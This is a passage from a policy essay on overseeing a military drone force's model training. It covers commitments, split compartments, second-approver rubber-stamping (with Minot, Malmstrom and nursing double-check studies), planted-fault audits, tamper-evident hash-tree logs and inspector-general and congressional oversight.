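The force publishes the commitments 18, 4 and 3. A reviewer cannot tell which label the 18 hides, because a label of 0 with the random number 9 would also give 18. The force then reveals only that the labels add up to 2 and the random numbers to 10. The reviewer multiplies the commitments (18 × 4 × 3 = 216), which leaves a remainder of 9, and checks that 2² × 3¹⁰ = 236,196 leaves the same remainder. The reviewer now knows how many vehicles have a military label, but not which ones.

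Real schemes use enormous numbers so that the force cannot find false totals that fit. They also require a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. Here it would show that every hidden label is either 0 or 1.

A drone force could use this method to prove what share of the white pickups in its training data have military labels. However, someone inside the compartment must first decide which images show white pickups, and the proof would hold even if that person or the labelers were wrong. Cryptographers can also prove that approved code turned the committed images into a given set of weights, but for now this takes far more computing than the training. For a small detector, having a cleared reviewer repeat the run inside the compartment takes much less computing.

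Commitments are probably more useful as a record. If investigators gain access years later, they can check that the force is showing them the original images.

### Tests built from unclassified material

The outside laboratory could also avoid secret data by filming ordinary trucks with a commercial infrared camera and writing scenarios based on published rules of engagement. It could then let anyone criticize the tests. These tests would probably reveal a detector that marks white pickups as military everywhere. They would miss faults that show up only in the secret camera's images and could not cover vehicles whose existence is secret.

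A cleared reviewer could check how far to trust the public tests by running several versions of the detector on both the public and the classified images. If the versions that do badly on one set also do badly on the other, the public tests are a fair guide.

A detector's test results may have to be secret even if the images are not. An enemy with a list of the trucks that the detector misses would know which trucks to use. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, warned DefenseScoop that an adversary can work out sensitive facts by combining pieces of declassified information. A laboratory could expose such facts in the same way by publishing a series of results that each look harmless.

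### The cost of dividing knowledge

Compartments make sabotage by an insider harder. An engineer who cannot see the test images, for instance, cannot keep adjusting a hidden fault until it passes the tests undetected. But dividing the knowledge can also hide a fault from honest reviewers.

Suppose the training data for a vehicle detector is split between two compartments, one holding the drones' flight routes and the other holding the images with the locations removed. Of the 1,000 vehicles in the images, 500 come from flights over enemy depots, where all are military, and 500 from flights over market towns, where all are civilian. The reviewer who sees the routes finds an even split and has no reason to object. Of the 500 white vehicles, 450 come from the depots. The reviewer who sees the images notices that 90 percent of the white vehicles are military, but cannot tell whether that is true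 of the whole region or only of the places where the drones flew. Neither reviewer can see that the choice of flights is training the detector to treat white paint as a military feature.

Companies can also divide knowledge for their own reasons. A Pentagon analyst thought the A-12's two contractors held back technology from each other because they were competing for another aircraft. Feinberg complained in an October 2026 order that current classification procedures trap "vital data in stovepipes."

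The drone force should therefore give at least one reviewer from outside the program access to the routes, images and test results together, starting before anyone collects the images. A second cleared reviewer could repeat the training run while the outside laboratory studies the base model and runs its own unclassified tests. If the program refuses to admit anyone from outside, the release official should treat the detector as unreviewed, even if it scored well on the program's own tests.

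## Why second approvals become rubber stamps

An outside reviewer who has read 200 sound training jobs may barely look at the next one, even if the force worked hard to get that person access to the compartment. A joint-approval rule can remain in effect for years after the second signer has stopped checking the work.

Second approvals can become rubber stamps even when nobody is lazy or corrupt. Each approver may check less carefully because they know someone else is also reviewing the job. Rank adds pressure, since a captain who refuses to sign after a colonel has approved implies that the colonel missed something. Deadlines also encourage signing, because a unit waiting for a new model notices a late signature the same day but may not discover a missed fault for months.

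Bad jobs are also rare. If one job in 1,000 is bad and an approver reviews ten a week, the approver will see a bad one about once every two years. Until then, skimming a job produces the same result as reading it carefully and takes much less time.

### Sagan's argument against extra safeguards

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding safeguards can make a system less safe. He was responding to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the September 2001 attacks. Any new guard could turn traitor and defeat the other safeguards from inside. Guards may also slacken because they expect their colleagues to do the work, which Sagan called social shirking. Managers who feel better protected may take bigger risks. Similarly, a drone force might retrain its model more often because two people sign every job.

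Shirking alone can cancel the benefit of a second approver. Suppose a person who knows that nobody else will look catches 90 percent of bad jobs. Two people who stay that careful, and whose misses are independent, would catch 99 percent. If each relaxes and catches only 60 percent, the pair catches

1 − 0.4² = 0.84, or 84 percent,

which is worse than one careful person. The pair does better than the careful individual only if each of them still catches more than about 68 percent.

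Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates adding guards to a simple security system. The results support two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including the danger that one guard defeats the rest, but real guards may not behave as the simulation assumes. Bunn's *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* cites some evidence of harmful side effects at American nuclear plants after regulators ordered more security. But Bunn replies that Sagan's argument shows only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that extra guards would bring no benefit.

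### The flight from Minot

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that the crew did not know about. The Air Force was moving 12 cruise missiles, six under each wing on a frame called a pylon, and staff should have removed all the warheads beforehand. Minot's munitions staff had changed the plan to swap one of the two pylons for another, but the crews' daily work documents still listed the original, which still had its warheads.

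A person can tell an armed missile from a harmless one only by looking through a small window in its side, and several people should have looked. The table combines testimony from the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008) with *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons*, an Air University study by Spencer, Ludin and Nelson (2012).

| Who | What they should have done | What they did |
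|---|---|---|
| Crew opening the storage building | Check every missile before any other work began | Did not check properly |
| Deputy maintenance chief | Report any mismatch | Noticed the wrong pylon number and did not tell the supervisor |
| Munitions scheduling office | Confirm the pylon's status before letting it move | Gave permission without confirming |
| Tow driver | Check the payloads | Did not check |
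| Aircraft crew chief | Check the payloads before accepting them | Signed for the missiles without checking, and had no training in nuclear weapons |
| Radar navigator | Check all 12 missiles | Checked one, on the harmless pylon |
| Aircraft commander | Confirm that the crew had checked every missile | Did not confirm |

The bomber sat unguarded at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew there followed its checklist, looked through the windows and found the warheads. An Air Force general agreed at the Senate hearing that about 25 people had failed in some duty.

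The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a panel that advises the secretary of defense, traced the failure to years of small shortcuts. Crews were supposed to spend about 45 minutes checking the storage building before doing anything else, but they had begun hooking up the trailer during the check. They had once marked harmless missiles with orange cones and placards on several sides, but by 2007 a single sheet of paper was considered enough. The bomber force had stopped requiring a signed record of serial numbers at each handover, although the crews of land-based missiles still kept one. Spencer and colleagues add that someone had removed a safety check from the loading checklist during the previous ten years, and that it was unclear whether headquarters knew.

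Shortcuts like these save time and usually do no harm, so they gradually replace the written rule. Other groups still assume the rule is in force and rely on it when they take their own shortcuts. By 2007, practice had drifted so far from the rule that some crew members did not think "verify" meant they had to look at the missile.

Minot was a common-cause failure. Every check failed because the people responsible for it believed the missiles were harmless. A drone force could make the same mistake with training jobs labeled as a routine monthly update. If both approvers check less carefully when they see that label, adding a third will help very little, and an insider will use the label to get a harmful job approved.

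### Cheating at Malmstrom

In 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to their monthly proficiency tests, partly by text message. The number of officers implicated eventually reached 100. Investigators substantiated 79 of the 88 cases they reviewed, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). The 79 included people who knew about the cheating and did not report it. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that 28 had both sent and received answers and another 30 had received test information.

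The cheating may have lasted two years, and the Air Force found it only because agents in a drug investigation searched some officers' phones.

The pass mark on the missile officers' test was 90 percent, and the general in charge said none of the officers needed the answers to pass. They cheated to score 100, because commanders sometimes used test scores alone to decide promotions. Officers also believed that any mistake could end a career, so they hid their weaknesses. The Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* reports that investigators found no commander who knew about the specific cheating, but 60.2 percent of the officers they surveyed agreed to some extent that squadron leaders were aware of improper behavior. Nine commanders lost their posts, and the head of the missile wing resigned.

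Malmstrom was a failure of testing, and the Air Force maintained that the missiles were never at risk. But dozens of screened officers kept quiet about something most of their friends were doing, in a force that depends on colleagues reporting one another. The demand for perfection also made the scores useless, because a commander could not tell a competent officer from one whose friend had supplied the answers. A drone force that praised approvers for never delaying a job, or never missing a fault, would likewise get spotless records that it could not use to judge them.

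### What hospitals have measured

Hospitals have the best numbers on double-checking, because many require two nurses to check a medicine and researchers can count the errors. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses, and nurses nearly always did one. But the second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases, or 1 percent. In 92.5 percent, one nurse gave the other information that could sway the result, such as a dose already worked out.

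When the rules required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11 percent lower with one than without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The odds were 29 percent lower when nurses chose to double-check without being told to, and chance is a less likely explanation for that difference. Those nurses may have been more careful, and they may also have picked the doses that worried them, where a second look helps most. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

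A randomized trial published in March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, tested what happens when the second check really is independent. Researchers planted errors in simulated doses and had 82 nurses look for them alone and in pairs. Single nurses caught 66.3 percent and pairs caught 77.7 percent. If two nurses each caught 66.3 percent and their misses were independent, a pair would have caught

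1 − 0.337² = 0.886, or 88.6 percent.

The pairs therefore achieved about half the possible gain. Some errors are probably hard for anyone to spot, but the researchers also found social loafing. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26 percent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Pairing did not significantly help these nurses, while experienced nurses improved from 63.2 to 82.5 percent.

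Other results are mixed. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) also found that pairs caught more errors in a simulation. A 2020 review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm on real wards. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses caught none of the 29 errors that reached the double-check. In 14 of those cases, the two nurses discussed the incorrect step and still approved it.

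*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, called the two-nurse checks there "performative at best." One nurse explained that a dose had not changed in three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today." *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, found that nurses also skipped checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, a missing second nurse or a belief that the risk was low.

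The habits will probably carry over to military approvers better than the percentages. A nurse can check a syringe against a written prescription, but an approver has no comparable reference for how a model should behave. The 2026 trial planted more than one error for every two doses, which gave its nurses good reason to stay alert. Approvers who almost never see a bad job will probably do worse. They also have to watch for an insider trying to fool them, which the nurses did not.

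### More changes than anyone can read

Code review is a closer comparison than medicine, because software teams have long asked a second programmer to review code, although code is far easier to read than model weights. The number of code changes is growing because AI now writes most of the code at some laboratories. Similarly, a drone force that used AI agents to prepare training jobs could submit many more jobs without hiring more approvers.

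Suppose the force has five full-time approvers with a combined 200 hours a week. If it makes 16 changes a week and each needs two reviews, an approver can spend just over six hours on each review, enough to look at 2,000 images whose labels changed. If AI agents raise the number of changes to 160 a week, the time per review falls to about 38 minutes. The approvers can then delay most of the jobs or sign without checking them properly, and their commander will complain only about the delays.

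The Pentagon's AI oversight staff is thin. GAO reported in October 2026 that the Department of Defense had counted 378 uses of AI by February. At that time, the office that leads its responsible-AI program had filled three of its ten authorized posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*), or one person for every 126 uses.

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) also reports GAO's finding that the council coordinating this work across the Department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities. The council still had no charter setting out who does what or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it was "at risk of lapsing again." As of April 2026, 29 of the program's 64 planned tasks were incomplete. The Department accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address staffing,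 but the office had said it was unlikely to fill the vacancies during its reorganization.

GAO also asked ten military services and agencies about one AI system each. Four said that none of their system's requirements matched the Department's responsible-AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor its output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten systems cannot represent all 378, and the office's three staff members write guidance and tools rather than approve training jobs. Still, the Department has struggled to staff one small office and keep one council meeting, and it would have to do much better to keep a pool of expert approvers fully staffed for years.

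### Remedies

The hospital studies most clearly support blind review, in which the second approver does not know what the first one decided. A military can enforce much of this by having the scheduler hide each approver's notes and decision until both have finished. The scheduler should also hide the engineer's own summary until then, since a persuasive summary can sway both approvers. Software can't stop colleagues from talking in person, but pairing approvers at random would make it harder for them to know whom to talk to. The 2026 trial suggests that blind review will help much less if one of the approvers is a beginner.

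The evidence also favors fewer, deeper reviews. Zhao and colleagues recommend saving independent double-checks for higher-risk situations, and the 2026 trial concluded that they may be unsuitable as a universal rule. Experience with nuclear inspections supports the same approach. Retired General Larry Welch, who led the Defense Science Board's inquiry into Minot, told senators that the inspections had become "too thin" to demonstrate readiness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. Some had covered the preparation of only one aircraft. Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* reports that the board recommended fewer inspections of nuclear units about three and a half years after the flight.

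If signed plans for routine retraining covered 144 of the drone force's 160 weekly changes, the approvers would again have six hours to review each of the other 16. They should also fully review a few routine jobs chosen at random. Otherwise an insider could avoid review by keeping a bad change within the plan.

A security team could test whether approvers are still catching faults by slipping jobs with known faults, such as a changed penalty or a slanted set of images, into the queue and recording who signs them. An approver who reviews ten jobs a week would get about ten tests a year if one job in 50 had a planted fault. Someone who catches 60 percent of faults would have only a 5 percent chance of catching at least nine of the ten, compared with about 74 percent for someone who catches 90 percent. The scheduler must refuse to run these jobs even if both approvers sign.

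The nurse trial shows that planted errors can measure how well people check, but it did not test whether planting them keeps people alert for years. Malmstrom suggests that if promotions depended on the results, approvers would warn one another about the planted jobs. A force would do better to use the results mainly to fix tools, training and workloads, and to keep changing the planted faults.

Approvers should also record their reasons, but only on a form they cannot complete without examining what they are approving. After Minot, the Defense Science Board wanted crews to verify serial numbers and sign for them at every handover. A hash is a poor substitute for a serial number because a computer can fill it in without the approver checking anything. A better form would ask which three label changes worried the approver most and what he or she did about them. If the same note, "reviewed,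 no issues", appears on 400 approvals, that is good evidence that nobody is reviewing them. Zhao and colleagues found that reminders, co-signing tools and regular feedback made nurses more likely to carry out their checks, but the studies were few and inconsistent, and a completed check may still miss the error.

Published refusal rates can reveal a rubber stamp from outside. Suppose 2 percent of jobs have a fault worth sending back and the approvers catch half of them. Over 1,000 jobs they should return about ten, and the chance that they return none is

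0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about one in 23,000.

A pool of approvers that has never refused a job would need a very good explanation. A low refusal rate could mean that the engineers were careful, so the force should publish the rate beside the approvers' results on planted faults. It should not set a target for refusals, because approvers would find objections just to meet it.

A second approval doesn't help if the person who notices a fault stays quiet. The deputy at Minot saw the wrong pylon number and told no supervisor. The public testimony does not explain why, and fear may not have been the reason. But Malmstrom's officers did fear the consequences of admitting a mistake, and Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. A force could have the junior approver decide first, let either approver pause a job without fully justifying it that day, and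 keep refusals out of performance reviews. These protections are weaker if both approvers share a commander who wants the job finished.

Joint approval can easily remain a formal requirement for years, but it works as a check only if the approvers catch faults. A force can learn how many they catch only by planting faults and counting the ones they find. If a single careful reviewer would catch 90 percent of the planted faults and each member of a pair catches fewer than 68 percent, the second signature has probably made the reviews worse. The force should still keep the second signature, because it means an insider has to get a change past another person, but it should reduce the number of jobs until the approvers have time to read them.

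## Records that show inspectors and Congress what was changed

Two approvers who conspire can sign a bad training job, and the scheduler will run it. Investigators may still catch them if they have an accurate record of what the pair approved. An ordinary log file is weak evidence because an administrator can change a name in it.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping training data on write-once devices, which accept new data but cannot alter what is already stored, with copies in several places. A force could store its log the same way. But someone who controls the device can replace it with a new one containing different entries, so inspectors need a way to check that they are reading the original.

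### Linking the entries

A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect that an entry was changed, though it can't prevent the change. The simplest kind links its entries with hashes, the same kind of fixed-length numbers that identify the files in a signed job manifest. The computer calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous hash.

A toy hash chain multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the new entry, and keeps the remainder after division by 97. With a starting hash of 0, the entries 12, 40 and 7 produce the hashes 12, 24 and 72.

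31 × 0 + 12 = 12, which stays 12.

31 × 12 + 40 = 412, which leaves 24.

31 × 24 + 7 = 751, which leaves 72.

If someone later changes the first entry to 13, the hashes become 13, 55 and 63. An inspector who had written down only the original final hash, 72, would know that something earlier had changed. Real hashes are far too long for a forger to find false entries that produce the same final hash.

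The inspector must have a copy of that 72 from before the change, because an administrator who controls the whole log can forge an entry and recalculate every later hash so that the new chain looks consistent. Chains are also slow to check. To match one old entry to the latest hash, an inspector has to work through every later entry, including some from compartments that the inspector is not allowed to enter.

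### Hash trees

A hash tree makes checking much faster. The computer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single number remains, called the root. If anyone changes an entry, the root changes too.

In a log of eight entries, an inspector who holds the root and the third entry needs only three more hashes to check that the entry is there: the hash of the fourth entry, the combined hash of the first two, and the combined hash of the last four. The inspector hashes the third entry, combines the result with the other three hashes in order, and checks whether the final hash matches the root.

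Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to this proof. Since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, an inspector needs about 20 hashes to confirm that an entry is in a log of a million entries, or about 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A similar proof of roughly the same size shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unaltered and in the same order.

The extra hashes reveal nothing useful about the other entries, as long as each entry includes a secret random number. An inspector admitted to one compartment could therefore check its entries without seeing any others. Without the random number, someone could guess a short entry such as "approved" and check the guess against the hash.

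### Outside witnesses

A dishonest operator could keep two logs, one for the drones that includes a bad release and one for inspectors that leaves it out. Each log would have a valid root and pass every check described so far. The inspectors would discover the deception only if they compared their root with the one on the drones.

Independent organizations called witnesses make that comparison routinely. Each witness keeps a record of the last root it signed, and signs a new one only after receiving proof that the new log extends the old one. Inspectors and drones then reject any root without enough witness signatures.

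If the rule requires signatures from three of five witnesses, two conflicting logs need six signatures in total, so at least one witness must sign both. The operator would have to corrupt or deceive that witness. A four-of-five rule raises this minimum to three witnesses (4 + 4 − 5), but the force could not add to the log whenever two witnesses were unavailable.

Witnesses don't need access to a classified compartment, because they see only hashes and the number of entries. That number could reveal how often the force retrains its models, so the force might add blank entries to keep the log growing at a steady rate. Making the witnesses independent is harder, because offices inside the Pentagon all answer to the secretary. Some witnesses should therefore come from elsewhere, such as GAO, which works for Congress.

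Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and issued themselves a false certificate for Google. Chrome now generally rejects a new public website certificate unless it comes with evidence that public logs have accepted it. Anyone can search those logs for a fake. Very few people would be allowed to read a military log, so a force would depend more heavily on the log's witnesses.

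### What to record

A log is only as useful as its entries. For each training job, the drone force could record the following.

| What to record | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the base weights, images, labels, labeling guide, code and settings | Whether the job used the files that the approvers examined |
| Where and when each batch of data came from, and every filter applied to it | Which flights, suppliers or filters introduced a slant |
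| Any model that generated or labeled data | Whether that model could have passed on a fault |
| Random seeds, software versions and chip types | Whether a rerun produces the same weights |
| Each approver's name, reasons and time of signing | Whether one pair keeps approving doubtful jobs |
| Intended behavior and test results | Whether the approvers ignored a warning |
| Refusals, withdrawals, objections and overrides | Whether someone resubmitted the job until it passed |
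| Hash of the new weights, with thresholds and standing instructions | What the drones were running on a given day |

The entries on filters and model-generated data follow Banerjee and Aarne, who want developers to log every transformation of the data so that investigators can trace where corrupted material entered.

Approvers should enter their reasons before the job runs, since people tend to remember their reasons as better than they were after something has gone wrong. The record should include dissent for the same reason. If a tester objects and the commander overrides the objection, both statements should be recorded. However, a permanent record could make people more reluctant to object.

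The log needs to hold only the hash of each record, while the full documents stay in the compartment. If someone destroys a document, its hash will remain in the log without a matching document.

### Storing every training step

The fullest record that Banerjee and Aarne describe covers every gradient step, the small adjustment that training makes to the weights after each batch of examples. For each step, it could include the weights before and after, the gradients used to calculate the adjustment, the optimizer's running averages, the settings, the error score, the random seeds and the examples. This would take so much storage that they call for research into a method that scales.

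The weights after one step are the weights before the next, so the force can save them just once. It must still store about four numbers for every weight: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages. The table compares this with methods that need less storage for a run of 10,000 steps, using four bytes per number for the vehicle detector and two for the language model.

| Method | Detector with 50 million weights | Language model with a trillion weights |
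|---|---|---|
| Save all four numbers at every step | 8 terabytes | 80,000 terabytes |
| Save weights and running averages every 100 steps | 61 gigabytes | 606 terabytes |
| Save only a hash of the weights at every step | 320 kilobytes | 320 kilobytes |

Every method also requires the force to keep the training data. Hashes take almost no storage, but nobody can recover weights from them, so they are useful only if the force can repeat the training exactly. Combining hashes with occasional snapshots is probably the best use of storage. An inspector could rerun the 100 steps after a snapshot and find the first step where the hashes differ, which would narrow the search to a single batch of data.

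### Signed models and bills of materials

Some of these records already have standard formats. A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, and the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has published a method for signing models, in which the developer signs a list of hashes covering all the model's files. The signature shows that the files have not changed since the developer signed them, but not how the developer trained the model.

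In a statement accompanying the defense act of December 2025, Congress indicated that the Pentagon's policies on software bills of materials should also apply to AI systems "where feasible," according to Courtney. He proposes a seven-part bill of materials for AI that would accompany any model one service passes to another. It would describe the model, its data, how the developer trained it (including settings and intermediate checkpoints), any pre-trained components, the software it depends on, the results of security tests and the government's rights to each part.

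Courtney designed this document to help a service accept another service's model quickly, and it would serve that purpose well. It does not list who approved each change, why they approved it or who objected, so investigators looking for collusion would also need the log.

### The Pentagon's inspector general

The Defense Department's inspector general is an obvious reader for such a log. Under *Title 5* of the U.S. Code, the inspector general cannot be a member of the armed forces and may start audits and investigations throughout the Department. The office can subpoena testimony from people outside the federal government, so it could question an AI company's engineers about a training run. It must notify the attorney general seven days before issuing a subpoena, which a court can enforce.

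The older text of the Inspector General Act, posted by the housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG), normally bars agency heads from stopping an inspector general's inquiry. But the secretary of defense can halt an audit, investigation or subpoena that requires access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence or certain other secrets, after determining that halting it is necessary for national security. An inquiry into a targeting model could easily require access to such material.

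The inspector general then has 30 days to tell Congress, and the secretary has another 30 to explain. The committees could wait 60 days for the reasons, and a force that retrains its detector every week would release eight more versions in that time.

Congress gets this notice only if the secretary uses the power. In April 2026 the inspector general, Platte Moring, declined to investigate a matter that the secretary had "decided not to pursue," according to *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026) by CREW, a watchdog group that had received the refusal and was criticizing it. If an inspector general defers voluntarily, the secretary has nothing to prohibit, so the law does not require the notice.

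### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities," according to House Oversight Democrats' *Protect Our Watchdogs Act*. They included Robert Storch at the Pentagon. Just Security's *Should Inspectors General Be Moved to the Legislative Branch* explains that a 2008 law required 30 days' written notice to Congress before a removal and a 2022 law also required a detailed justification, but Congress received neither.

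Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had violated the Inspector General Act but refused to reinstate them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). She reasoned that losing 30 days in office was not irreparable harm, and that the president could lawfully dismiss them again after giving proper notice. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* shows that she then paused the case pending a Supreme Court ruling on the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission.

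On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided 6–3 that Congress could not limit the president to removing those commissioners for cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The decision probably dooms the Protect Our Watchdogs Act, which would allow the removal of inspectors general only for cause. A requirement to give notice and reasons restricts the president less and might survive. By late July, both sides in Storch's case were preparing to ask for judgment without a trial, and the court had granted no relief.

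The Pentagon had no Senate-confirmed inspector general for nearly 11 months, until Platte Moring took office on December 22, 2025 (Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Platte Moring Assumes the Role of Department of Defense Inspector General* (2025)). Across the government, 29 of 72 inspector general posts were vacant at the end of 2025, and Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) found the same number vacant in July 2026.

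Congress has considered opposing bills on inspectors general. Six senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *Inspectors General Independence Act* (2026) in January, and the Senate referred it to a committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725* (2026), which the House oversight committee advanced, would abolish the council that sets standards for inspectors general and examines complaints against them. The White House budget office would take over many of the council's duties. That office had already shut the council down for 48 days in 2025 by withholding its money.

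A former inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security argues against the bill in POGO's *Congress Should Reject Newest Attempt To Defang Watchdogs*. When a 2015 Justice Department opinion limited inspectors general's access to agency records, their council organized a protest letter signed by more than 60 of them, and Congress restored the access the next year. Inspectors who are refused access to a training log might need similar help.

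### What Congress can see

The armed services committees oversee the Pentagon, and the intelligence committees oversee the intelligence agencies. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is part of the Pentagon and is also an intelligence agency, so both sets of committees have a claim to examine its work on Maven.

Congress's access shrinks as secrecy increases. By law, the Pentagon sends the armed services and appropriations committees a yearly report on its special access programs, the restricted programs whose rules can keep outside reviewers away. If including some details would harm national security, the secretary can leave them out and give them only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. For covert actions, the president can limit the first notice to eight congressional leaders.

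Those few members could learn that a program was training a targeting model, but they would have little time to read its log and few staff allowed to help. A yearly report would also be a poor way to follow a model that changes every week. Congress could require the Pentagon to give each new root to a witness in the legislative branch, even for the most restricted programs. If the committees later gained access, they could check whether anybody had rewritten the log in the meantime.

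### Who will read the log

Even if no one tampers with the log, it would have no entry for a model that an engineer trained on a computer outside the pipeline. The force can limit the damage by having its drones reject any weights without proof that their release is in the log. To use the weights on a drone, the engineer would then have to log their release, and inspectors could see that no approved training job had produced them.

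A log does not prove that the approvers made a wise decision. Two conspirators can record correct hashes, valid signatures and a plausible but false reason for choosing biased training images. The entry is permanent, but nobody will discover the problem unless someone looks at the images and understands what is wrong with them.

That takes staff. A force that makes 160 changes a week adds 8,320 entries a year. If inspectors fully review 400 of them at six hours each, the work takes 2,400 hours, slightly more than one person's year. Should conspirators have approved ten bad jobs, the chance that a random sample of 400 includes at least one is

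1 − (1 − 400/8,320)¹⁰ ≈ 0.39, or 39 percent.

Inspectors would do better with a lead, such as an analyst's complaint about white pickups. They could then pull the records of every job that used the suspect images or that the same two people had signed.

The Pentagon has a poor history of keeping records that auditors can trace. *Watchdog flags fraud, failed Pentagon audit as defense priorities* (Sampson, 2026) reports that it failed its ninth financial audit in a row in November 2026, and GAO has found the Pentagon's responsible-AI office badly understaffed. The drone force should therefore place a full copy of its log with an organization outside the Pentagon and pay for at least two cleared specialists there to read it, because a copy that nobody has time to read would help only after a disaster.
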